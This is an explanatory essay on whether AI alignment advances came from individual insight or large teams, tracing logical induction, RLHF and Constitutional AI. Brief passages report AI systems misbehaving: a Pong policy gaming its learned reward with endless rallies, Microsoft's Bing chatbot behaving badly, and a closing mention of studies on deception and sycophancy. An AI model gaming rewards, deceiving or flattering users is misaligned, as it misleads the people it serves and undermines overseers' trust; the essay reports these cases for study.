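# Did past advances in AI alignment come from lone insights or large teams?

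## What is the disagreement, and what would count as evidence?

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The field was tiny until recently, with about 150 people working full-time on its technical side in the early 2020s and perhaps five a decade earlier. Its members disagree about how it advances. Some hold the genius view, that progress depends mainly on a few exceptional researchers with original ideas. Others hold the many-researchers view, that it depends mainly on the combined work of many competent ones. The answer affects funding and careers, since a funder who accepts the genius view will look for a few rare people and protect their time, while a funder who accepts the many-researchers view will pay for training programmes.

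The field now has enough history to test these views. Its well-known results include logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. They also include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward learned from people's choices between outputs, and Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a model judges and revises outputs according to written principles. Other well-known results concern what happens inside neural networks.

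### The case for rare people

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, whenever someone arrived with the vision to push in a promising direction, it was a new direction. He thought that the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on learning from human feedback, did not reinforce each other, and that adding a third independent thinker sped up neither. He reasoned that the space of possible approaches is enormous and that people whose intuition can guide them through it are "pretty rare", so each new one is likely to head somewhere else. He thought assistants and good operational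 support might double one visionary's speed. He had tried several ways of getting capable leaders to work together and had failed, though he allowed that others might succeed.

The claim that good research leaders are rare is separate from the claim that their efforts do not combine. The efforts of ordinary researchers would also fail to combine if each of them chose their own direction, and some of Soares's readers thought that this was part of what had happened. They pointed out that academic journals push authors to build on existing literature, whereas the forums where alignment researchers publish reward people for inventing their own formalism.

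Soares distinguishes two kinds of alignment work in *A note about differential technological development*. One is observing how current models behave, which many people can do in parallel. The other needs a good theoretical framework and is more serial. In the worst case, it has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the framework. If he is right, a theory such as logical induction should look more like one person's insight than an experimental method such as RLHF does.

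In *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) took a harsher view. He wrote that the field has no "recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place", and that a billion dollars spent on it would produce mostly noise. He wanted people who could notice the lethal difficulties without anyone pointing them out, an ability he did not know how to teach. He expected little from paying famous, clever people $5 million each, because someone who excelled in a field where results quickly prove right or wrong may do badly in one where they don't. His test was whether a person could have written the list from scratch. He said nobody else had, and concluded that he was still the only person who could.

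That claim is unusually easy to check, and some people who replied to the post did so. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, cited earlier writing by other people on several of the points. Yudkowsky invited him to name foreseeable difficulties that the list had missed, and Hubinger produced five off the top of his head. Yudkowsky encouraged him to continue and publish them, but maintained that his own list had aimed at more central problems. He also acknowledged that Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge, among others, had in effect told him that the subject was important. The exchange shows that at least one other person could do this sort of work once the field existed. It can't show whether anyone would have done it without Yudkowsky, which is harder to establish and is the question the genius view depends on.

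Yudkowsky's view doesn't imply a small field either. In the world he imagines surviving, half the people who would have gone into string theory have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. He complains about who the field attracts and what it rewards.

### The case for many people

The simplest argument on the other side is that most hard scientific problems took thousands of researchers decades, so slow progress is roughly what to expect from 150 people and is little evidence of how hard alignment is. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site many alignment researchers use, have called for tens of thousands of people for this reason. More people could also make more separate attempts, which would improve the odds that one of them is right.

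The most developed form of the argument comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley and London, which some fellows extend by 6 to 12 months. MATS says it has tried since 2022 to "parallelize the field of AI safety as much as is prudent", though it adds that slower serial work would look better if there were more time. When it moved to three cohorts a year, it said that ambitious people "from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages" can contribute.

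Ryan Kidd, who helps run the programme, gave the reasoning in a memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023). He argued that there may be too little time for the existing teams to finish their work one after another, and that the field should hold a portfolio of approaches that would not all fail for the same reason. In his account, the field is short of research leads, who can open new lines of work rather than only speed up existing ones. A lead must be able to choose a problem, explain why it matters and change course when AI changes. Kidd therefore agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky on a good deal, but unlike them he thinks mentors can produce leads, because much of what a good researcher knows is unwritten and a newcomer can absorb it by working alongside one.

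In a later talk, *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, Kidd borrowed the argument, without fully endorsing it, that if making AI safe is as hard as the Apollo programme, it might take about 90,000 scientists and engineers. He also reported interviews with 31 leading figures in the field, who most often wanted what MATS calls "iterators". *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* contrasts these people, who find useful things to do within an established approach, with "connectors", who develop new approaches. So employers mostly want people to extend existing ideas. That supports training many researchers, but it doesn't show where the ideas come from.

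MATS grew from five participants in its pilot round to 120 participants and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort. It says more than 527 researchers have trained there since late 2021. MATS (2026) reports that its alumni and fellows had co-written over 160 papers with 7,800 citations by January 2026, and later that year MATS raised the totals to over 215 publications and 17,000 citations. It also reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in alignment, transparency or security. These numbers show that a programme can turn newcomers into publishing researchers at scale. Yudkowsky would answer that a field unable to recognise progress will cite noise as readily as anything else, and citation counts can't show that he is wrong.

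Critics of rapid growth make a more practical objection, that newcomers may slow down the best people. Some senior researchers complained that their surroundings had become worse for thinking as less experienced people joined, and one critic believed that the supply of new research agendas had shrunk while the field expanded. Others saw a burst of new groups in the same period, but the critic replied that most of those groups' agendas were at least five years old. *What just happened*, a retrospective whose author joined the AI company DeepMind in 2018, similarly describes a community that gave up conceptual clarity as it courted prestige and recruits. Both accounts are insiders' impressions, and neither includes a count of ideas per year.

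### Soares's toy model

Soares illustrated his worry with what he called a "crappy toy model". Suppose every visionary's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that path. If ten visionaries started together, they would all succeed in year 30, and having a hundred instead would save no time.

One reader objected to the assumption that each line of research takes a fixed 30 years. If the time is instead random, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, a line has about a 3% chance of succeeding in the coming year, however long people have already worked on it. Ten independent lines have ten times the rate of success, so the average wait for the first success falls to 30/10, or 3 years. This is the speed-up Soares meant by stacking, and it doesn't require the ten researchers to communicate.

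Neither assumption is very believable. The first ignores luck, and the second makes a solution as likely in a beginner's first year as in a year that follows two decades of groundwork. A compromise is to assume that every line takes 20 years plus a random, exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 years. One line still takes 30 years on average. With ten lines, the first success comes after 21 years on average, because only the random part shrinks, from 10 years to 1.

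| Time each line takes | 1 line | 2 lines | 10 lines | 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Exponential, mean 30 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 20-year minimum plus exponential, mean 10 | 30 | 25 | 21 | 20.1 |

(Average years until the first line succeeds.)

If the fixed model is right, a funder should spend everything on helping existing visionaries and nothing on finding new ones, since doubling a visionary's speed saves 15 years. If the exponential model is right, the funder should start as many independent lines of research as possible. Under the compromise model, the first few additional lines help a lot and the rest add almost nothing, because nobody can finish in less than 20 years. Soares said that real paths differ in length and that extra people help at least a little, so his view is closer to the compromise than to his own model.

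All three rows are based on the assumption that every line works in the end. Several readers thought it more likely that most lines lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. If each line has a 10% chance of being sound, ten independent lines have a 65% chance of including at least one that is (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Extra people would then make success more likely, even if they could not make it faster. This calculation, like the table, depends heavily on the lines being independent. Ten lines that share a mistaken premise are worth little more than one, which is why Kidd asks for approaches that fail for different reasons.

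### Team size, talent and the size of the field

Much of the argument conflates the number of people on a project, their talent, and the size of the field. A lone discoverer may be an ordinary researcher who happened to look in the right place, and a team of fifty may be carrying out one exceptional person's plan. Someone who believes firmly in genius may still want a huge field in order to find the geniuses. If one recruit in 500 has the rare ability, a field of 100 has an 18% chance of containing at least one such person, and a field of 1,000 has an 86% chance. The argument for keeping the field small needs a further premise, either that one can identify these people in advance or that the other researchers get in their way.

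Research on science in general is relevant mostly to the question of team size. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Wu, Wang and Evans, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It found that small teams tended to disrupt a field with new ideas and large teams tended to develop existing ones. According to AcaWiki's summary, the paper measures disruption as D = (i − j) / (i + j + k), where i is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. D runs from −1 for a paper that is cited only along with its predecessors to 1 for a paper that replaces them in later citations. The pattern appears even between teams of one and ten, according to The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, so it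 could matter for alignment papers of ordinary length and authorship. But D depends on citation habits as well as originality. A paper with i = 60, j = 20 and k = 20 has a D of 0.4. If it had listed more references, and 80 more later works had cited only those, D would fall to 0.22 with no change in the idea. Team size could therefore appear to affect originality partly because teams of different sizes have different referencing habits. The finding also doesn't imply that a field should be small. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends funding many small, largely disconnected efforts, as a venture capitalist would.

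### Four questions for each result

When LessWrong, the forum where Soares published his argument, selected the post for wider attention, the comment announcing the choice called the issue an important crux for alignment strategy. It asked for someone with a historian's bent to list important discoveries and look into how people had made them. Four questions make that request concrete:

1. Who had the idea?
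2. What earlier or parallel work existed?
3. How many people did it take to make the idea work?
4. How soon would someone else have found it?

A paper's author list is weak evidence on all four questions. The first author usually did most of the work but may not have had the idea. In one large group of MATS projects, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas at the start, fellows choose among them, and the fellow usually ends up as first or joint first author. Fellows in the same group may also pitch their own ideas, so one can't assume the idea was the mentor's. A long list may mean that forty people each solved part of the problem, or that one person solved it and the others built the computing systems and collected the data. Author lists also don't show whether a rival group was a month behind. Contribution statements, which list what each author did, help with the first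 and third questions. The other two require the authors' own accounts of how the work came about and, where they exist, disputes over priority, which give people a motive to dig out dates.

The fourth question best separates the two views, but it is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that never happened. The best evidence is independent discovery, where two or more groups reach the same result without copying each other. This suggests that no single person was indispensable, although all of the discoverers may have been exceptional. A long period without a rival discovery is weaker evidence for genius than it looks, because an easy idea can go unnoticed for years in a field of five people but might be found within weeks in a field of several hundred. Interpreting the gap between a discovery and its nearest rival therefore requires knowing how many people were working on the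 problem at the time.

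## Was logical induction one person's insight?

Logical induction is pure theory, so it is one of the cases most likely to support the genius view. It needed no large computing budget and no staff to label data. Its five authors all worked at MIRI. One of them, Soares, later argued that researchers don't stack. Another, Scott Garrabrant, has written an account, with dates, of how the idea developed.

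### Betting on unproved mathematics

Someone can have all the information needed to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π and still not know whether it is a 7, because they haven't had time to work it out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, every statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Anyone following the rule would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

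"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 0.50 is an offer to buy or sell that share at 50 cents. A slow process of deduction produces a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders look at the prices and place bets.

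The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit a market whose prices are the stated probabilities. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². It exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and about 7.6 trillion. The next number is a tower of exponents so tall that nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many sequences, suggests that about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301). A reasoner with no time to compute the digit should therefore assign a probability of about 0.30 to "the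 first digit of the nth number is 1".

Suppose a market prices that statement at 0.50 every day. A trader who sells one share a day receives 50 cents for each and pays out $1 on about 30% of them. After 1,000 shares, the trader has received $500 and paid out about $301, a profit of roughly 20 cents a share. The profit grows without limit, so the market fails the criterion. At a price of 0.20, a buyer would make about 10 cents a share instead, so the price must settle near 0.30 to prevent both kinds of profit.

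This calculation assumes that every bet pays out promptly. With numbers this large, the deductive process would take far longer than a day to settle each bet, and a trader who kept selling could build up unlimited potential losses in the meantime. The proof in *Logical Induction* prevents this by limiting the trader to one share's worth of unsettled bets at any time. The trader still makes about 20 cents a share, but waits much longer for it. The proof also assumes that the sequence looks random, meaning that no efficient strategy can pick out a subset of the numbers in which 1s are more or less common than usual.

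Other traders profit from inconsistency. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be certain of $1 without knowing what the statement means. Garrabrant and colleagues listed properties that earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner, and showed that any computable market that meets the criterion has ten of them. These include probabilities that become fully consistent in the limit and a reasoner's trust in its own future beliefs.

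### From a local meetup to a walk to work

Garrabrant's account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, begins in June 2013, when he was looking for a way to merge different probabilities for the same event. Over the next year he developed a procedure that would repeatedly find statements whose probabilities should sum to one but don't, and adjust them. He conjectured where this process would end up but had no proof.

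In December 2013 Garrabrant described the proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem, and had published his own solution in 2012. He told Garrabrant that the new proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his. Garrabrant writes that Demski was right and had the better version. In April 2014 they started a study group, the first of several with links to MIRI, and tried to prove the conjecture. They gave up on the proposal when they realised that some observations could drastically lower a statement's probability.

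That August they visited MIRI and talked with Soares, Yudkowsky, Christiano and another researcher, Benya Fallenstein. They discussed, among other things, what probability to give a claim about a very distant digit. Soon afterwards Garrabrant asked his study group to find an algorithm that arrives at the 0.30 in the example above without having that answer built in. He called this problem the Benford test. The group failed repeatedly for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly". For each candidate probability, it set short programs that grouped similar statements against other short programs that searched those groups for a subset that was true with a different frequency.

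The algorithm had a serious gap, because the probability it gave to a single statement might never settle. Demski's method did settle on a consistent set of probabilities, but it had not passed the Benford test. Garrabrant decided to look for one algorithm that did both, and he and his colleagues ended their 2015 paper by asking whether one exists.

Garrabrant approached the problem through smaller goals. In July 2015 he defined a stronger form of consistency but couldn't find an algorithm that achieved it. Fallenstein found one a couple of months later by modifying Demski's method. In November Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, based on an existing forecasting technique in which each hypothesis need not make a prediction every day. In January 2016 he solved a harder version of the test using a lemma that Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, had proved for another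 purpose.

The main insight came to Scott Garrabrant in February 2016, while he was walking to work. He saw that both of his goals were special cases of the rule that no gambler with finite wealth should be able to win without limit. One type of gambler can get rich from a market that fails the Benford test, and another from a market whose probabilities don't end up consistent. He told Demski and everyone at MIRI's office.

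The remaining obstacle was that the prices and the trades depend on each other. For example, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" is true at 49 cents and worth $1, so traders should buy it. At 50 cents it is false and worthless, so they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price balances the market. Taylor was the first to point out that requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the price solves this. A trader who buys five shares at 45 cents and sells five at 55 cents must then do nothing at some price in between, and the market can use that price.

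That same day, Garrabrant and Taylor proved that a single market can prevent every continuous trader from exploiting it, and that this is enough to achieve both goals. The published algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has essentially nothing to gain. After the proof, Garrabrant and his colleagues spent six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public. He says the first algorithm they found already had basically all the properties in the final paper.

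### How much depended on Garrabrant?

The lone-insight view fits the events of February 2016 well. One person saw what two separate problems had in common, and the core of the theory was finished within a day. He had also posed the Benford test and chosen the goal of combining it with consistency. The team worked for months afterward but didn't need to improve the algorithm.

The preceding 32 months fit the many-researchers view better. Without Demski, Garrabrant might have spent much longer on a bad proposal, and he would not have had the method that supplied half of the problem. Fallenstein reached a subgoal that Garrabrant had set but couldn't reach, and Taylor contributed both a lemma and the idea that made the proof work. The final paper thanks 13 people, along with four study groups and programmes. But most of these people knew each other and the circle was small, so this case is poor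 evidence for hiring hundreds of researchers.

Much of the idea was also older than any of them. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with Dutch-book arguments, which show that someone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for a real reasoner, since a bookmaker can win just by knowing a logical fact the reasoner hasn't worked out. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, asked for a weaker one. In 2013 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that any solution would have to take computing time into account. Garrabrant and colleagues credit all of this work and call the Dutch-book arguments a key inspiration. They also describe their results as an extension of a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, which used a prediction market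 as a learning algorithm.

The continuity step had a precedent too. A reader of a later summary of logical induction thought the summary should have mentioned defensive forecasting, a technique from the 2000s for choosing forecasts that a continuous betting strategy can't beat. Taylor compared the step to reflective oracles, a device that answers programs' queries about one another and does so at random where a fixed answer would cause a contradiction.

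Nobody else appears to have found the logical induction criterion independently, even though philosophers had been working on a closely related problem since the 1950s. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) wrote that there is still no fully satisfying framework for computable probabilities over the language of arithmetic. They were looking for a single fixed assignment of probabilities, and the most natural one they found is not computable. A logical inductor avoids this difficulty by revising its probabilities forever. The different framing seems to have mattered, and very few people were using it. Demski and Taylor were both close enough that they might have found the criterion within a few years, though this is a guess.

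Generalizing from cases like this one, a commenter in a later forum debate argued that the past decade's best work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning and goal-directed systems, had come from a very small group of people who were very smart but not academic superstars. The commenter thought that deep technical problems are usually solved by geniuses of a kind that appears a few times in a generation, by large groups, or by both together. Alignment had neither, the commenter said, so humanity had not yet made even a half-serious attempt at it.

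Another participant objected that Garrabrant is plainly a genius. The commenter replied that they had meant a much higher bar, which perhaps six living people would meet, and that Garrabrant himself saw a clear gap between his own ability and that of the mathematician Terence Tao. They thought that a dozen more people of Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities would be the kind of effort that has produced real progress in other fields. The genius view requires only exceptional people with original ideas, and Garrabrant fits that description. But the commenter wanted about 144 such people working at once, while the genius view relies on a few.

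### What has come of it?

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Their algorithm is extremely slow, nobody can compute in advance how long its probabilities will take to become accurate, and there is no obvious way to direct it towards a particular question. They hoped it would serve as an ideal to compare practical systems against, especially AI systems that have to reason about programs or themselves.

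Researchers were still discussing logical induction in 2026, mostly in theoretical work. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) suggests using it when AI agents can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. Earlier researchers had designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other side will. With logical induction, an agent could estimate how likely the other side is to cooperate while still searching for a proof.

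Kusum (2026) studies a related theory of ideal prediction in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. A rule such as "every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it" predicts only half of the bits in a sequence. Kusum turns it into a complete hypothesis by using the predictor's own forecasts for the other bits, and proves that the predictor must learn the rule. Garrabrant had noticed in November 2015 that hypotheses could use the overall forecast in this way.

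*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), the most practical descendant of logical induction, borrows the idea of limited traders to test whether language models contradict themselves. A model that gives 60% probability to both a claim and its negation will lose money to anyone who bets against both. Against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, such bets guaranteed a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against a trader cut the profit available from negations about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a reward for accurate confidence to the training objective prevented this collapse without reducing accuracy.

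The 2016 paper left open whether simple traders and standard training methods could teach a system to respect logical patterns. These experiments suggest that they can, at least on a small scale. However, the largest model often looked consistent only because it was almost certain of its answers, and the training did nothing to stop models from inventing facts.

None of this work uses logical induction to control an AI system's goals. The participant who defended Garrabrant's genius also doubted that the result was especially valuable for alignment, and the commenter on the other side replied that foundations are supposed to come first. For now, logical induction is progress on the theory of reasoning, and it will count as progress on alignment only if the researchers who think alignment will need that theory are right.

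## Did RLHF and Constitutional AI begin with individuals or with laboratories?

Unlike logical induction, RLHF can't be shown to work by a proof. Researchers have to pay people to judge what a computer does, train on their answers and see what happens. If alignment progress depends on many people anywhere, it should here.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the part of a system that chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible. This works well when a designer can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game, but it is unclear how to write one for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train policies on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily specify or demonstrate it. Their method has four steps:

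1. The policy acts for a while, and the software cuts recordings of its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip.
4. The policy trains on the predicted rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

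The reward model turns rewards into predictions with a formula that statisticians have used since 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

For summed rewards of 2 and 1, this gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, that the person picks the first clip. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts who will win. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so choices the model rated unlikely change it most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

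On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method used 700 comparisons to nearly match policies trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the method beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

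Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. But people had to keep making comparisons while the policy trained. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, one policy learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to win any, and played endless rallies.

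### From six authors to twenty

The 2017 paper has six authors. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei gave OpenAI as their affiliation, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg gave DeepMind. Tom Brown gave only a personal email address.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) cites a long line of earlier work on learning from human preferences and does not claim to have invented the idea. It says its algorithm takes the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and its method of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Akrour's group had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom, and relied on features designed by hand. The 2017 team handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games with no hand-designed features, and described this increase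 in scale as its key contribution.

So the idea was at least five years old, though deep reinforcement learning had only started to work on Atari games in 2013. Part of Christiano's contribution was his conviction that the idea was worth trying. He later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He was interested in more elaborate ways of supervising AI, which would need the same techniques.

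Moving from games to language took more people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In an OpenAI project the year before, labellers had liked summaries that copied sentences from the post, which the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues fixed this mostly by managing their labellers better. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size.

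Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Labellers first wrote example answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to imitate, then ranked its outputs to train a reward model. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

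| Paper | Authors | Paid labellers | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | 4 named, plus others | Up to 5,500 comparisons per task |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 9 | 36 named | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 20 | About 40 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

Most of the people added as the work grew were labellers, so the growth is weaker support for the many-researchers view than it looks. The research group stayed small and fairly continuous. Christiano co-wrote all three papers and led the 2020 team, and four of that team's nine authors also worked on InstructGPT. Scaling up required good management and a budget for thousands of hours of labelling, but not dozens of people with their own research ideas.

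### Would someone else have done it?

In early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against critics in the field who thought it had mainly made AI more profitable. Unlike in most disputes over credit, he had a reason to say that others would have done the work anyway, and his critics had a reason to say that it had depended on him and his colleagues.

Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF if he hadn't. He believed John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and expected that Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 and arrived at RLHF or something equally good. He thought that if the industry had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

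One critic replied that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens the critic's case. The critic excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The critic also considered Schulman weak evidence, because he too cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. An RLHF team with no ties to Christiano's circle would be more convincing evidence.

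Teams that developed RLHF independently are hard to find in the author lists. By 2022 Amodei and Brown, two of the 2017 paper's six authors, were at Anthropic. DeepMind, which had co-written that paper, trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback in 2022. One of Sparrow's authors, Geoffrey Irving, had also advised on early versions of OpenAI's summarisation project. The best candidate is a group led by Florian Böhm, which in 2019 learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and trained a summariser on it. This work came two years after the 2017 paper, so it doesn't count as independent discovery of the basic method, but it does suggest that outsiders would have applied the method to language without OpenAI's help.

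The two sides also disagreed about how much RLHF had added. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good dialogues. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly enough after its release to look commercially unworkable. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess, and another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

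Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters. He added that by the commenter's reasoning, making language models larger would have made no difference either, since somebody would have done it. He thought that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make results arrive sooner. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

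He found a different objection more compelling. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of those methods didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. They needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so he could have waited.

Christiano and his main critic disagreed about how long RLHF would have been delayed without him, and neither claimed that it would never have existed. Methods published in 2012 suggest that the delay would have been years rather than decades. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the genius view, but it is consistent with a weaker form, in which a few people with unusual convictions start work on an available idea before others see its value.

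### The fifty-one authors of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaced some of the human labellers with a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. In the first stage, the assistant answered a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer using a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this step four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing from 16 principles, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

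The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model uses a principle to choose the less harmful of two answers. People still judged helpfulness, in about 135,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. The new models also almost never dodged sensitive questions.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" has 51 authors, all at Anthropic, but according to its contribution statement, a much smaller group did the core research. Jared Kaplan came up with the main ideas in conversations with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath, and ran some of the first experiments. Bai developed the method further and designed and carried out most of the experiments. Askell helped with the early experiments, and Sandipan Kundu worked on harmlessness scores and on generating prompts automatically. Bai and Kaplan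 drafted the paper.

Most of the other contributors built what these five people used. One group trained the underlying language models. Others wrote the reinforcement learning software, made it faster to generate text from the models, or kept the computing cluster running. The statement omits 19 of the 51 authors and includes one person, thanked for work on data, who is not on the author list. Counting authors would therefore overstate the number of people who thought of Constitutional AI by a factor of about ten. But the five could hardly have done it alone, because they needed a 52-billion-parameter model and the software to train it, which few organisations had in 2022.

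Kaplan's idea also closely resembled other work. Bai and colleagues called three earlier methods of self-critique and written feedback "very similar" to their supervised stage. One of them, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), has a model revise its output using written feedback, then trains the model on the best of several revisions. The main difference is that in Constitutional AI the model writes its own feedback. Ethan Perez was an author of both papers. Bai and colleagues also compared their principles to the way DeepMind's Sparrow, from the same year, divided harmlessness into separate areas.

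The timing was probably no coincidence. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tested whether GPT-3 models could follow feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest model succeeded 38.5% of the time, the next largest 8.7% and the two smallest about 1%. Asking a model to correct itself was a poor idea before large models existed, and several groups were trying it soon after they appeared. Another laboratory would probably have assembled something like Constitutional AI within a year or two, although there is no record of one doing so independently.

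A few people still write the principles. Askell was the main author of the much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic's model Claude uses it to write and rank training examples for its later versions.

### Ideas against labour in 2026

In historical cases, it is hard to separate the value of an idea from the value of the work that went into testing it. Two experiments from August 2026 come closer, because they used AI systems to do research tasks and compared the systems with people.

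In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems that existing tests can measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt got about half an hour on one graphics processor.

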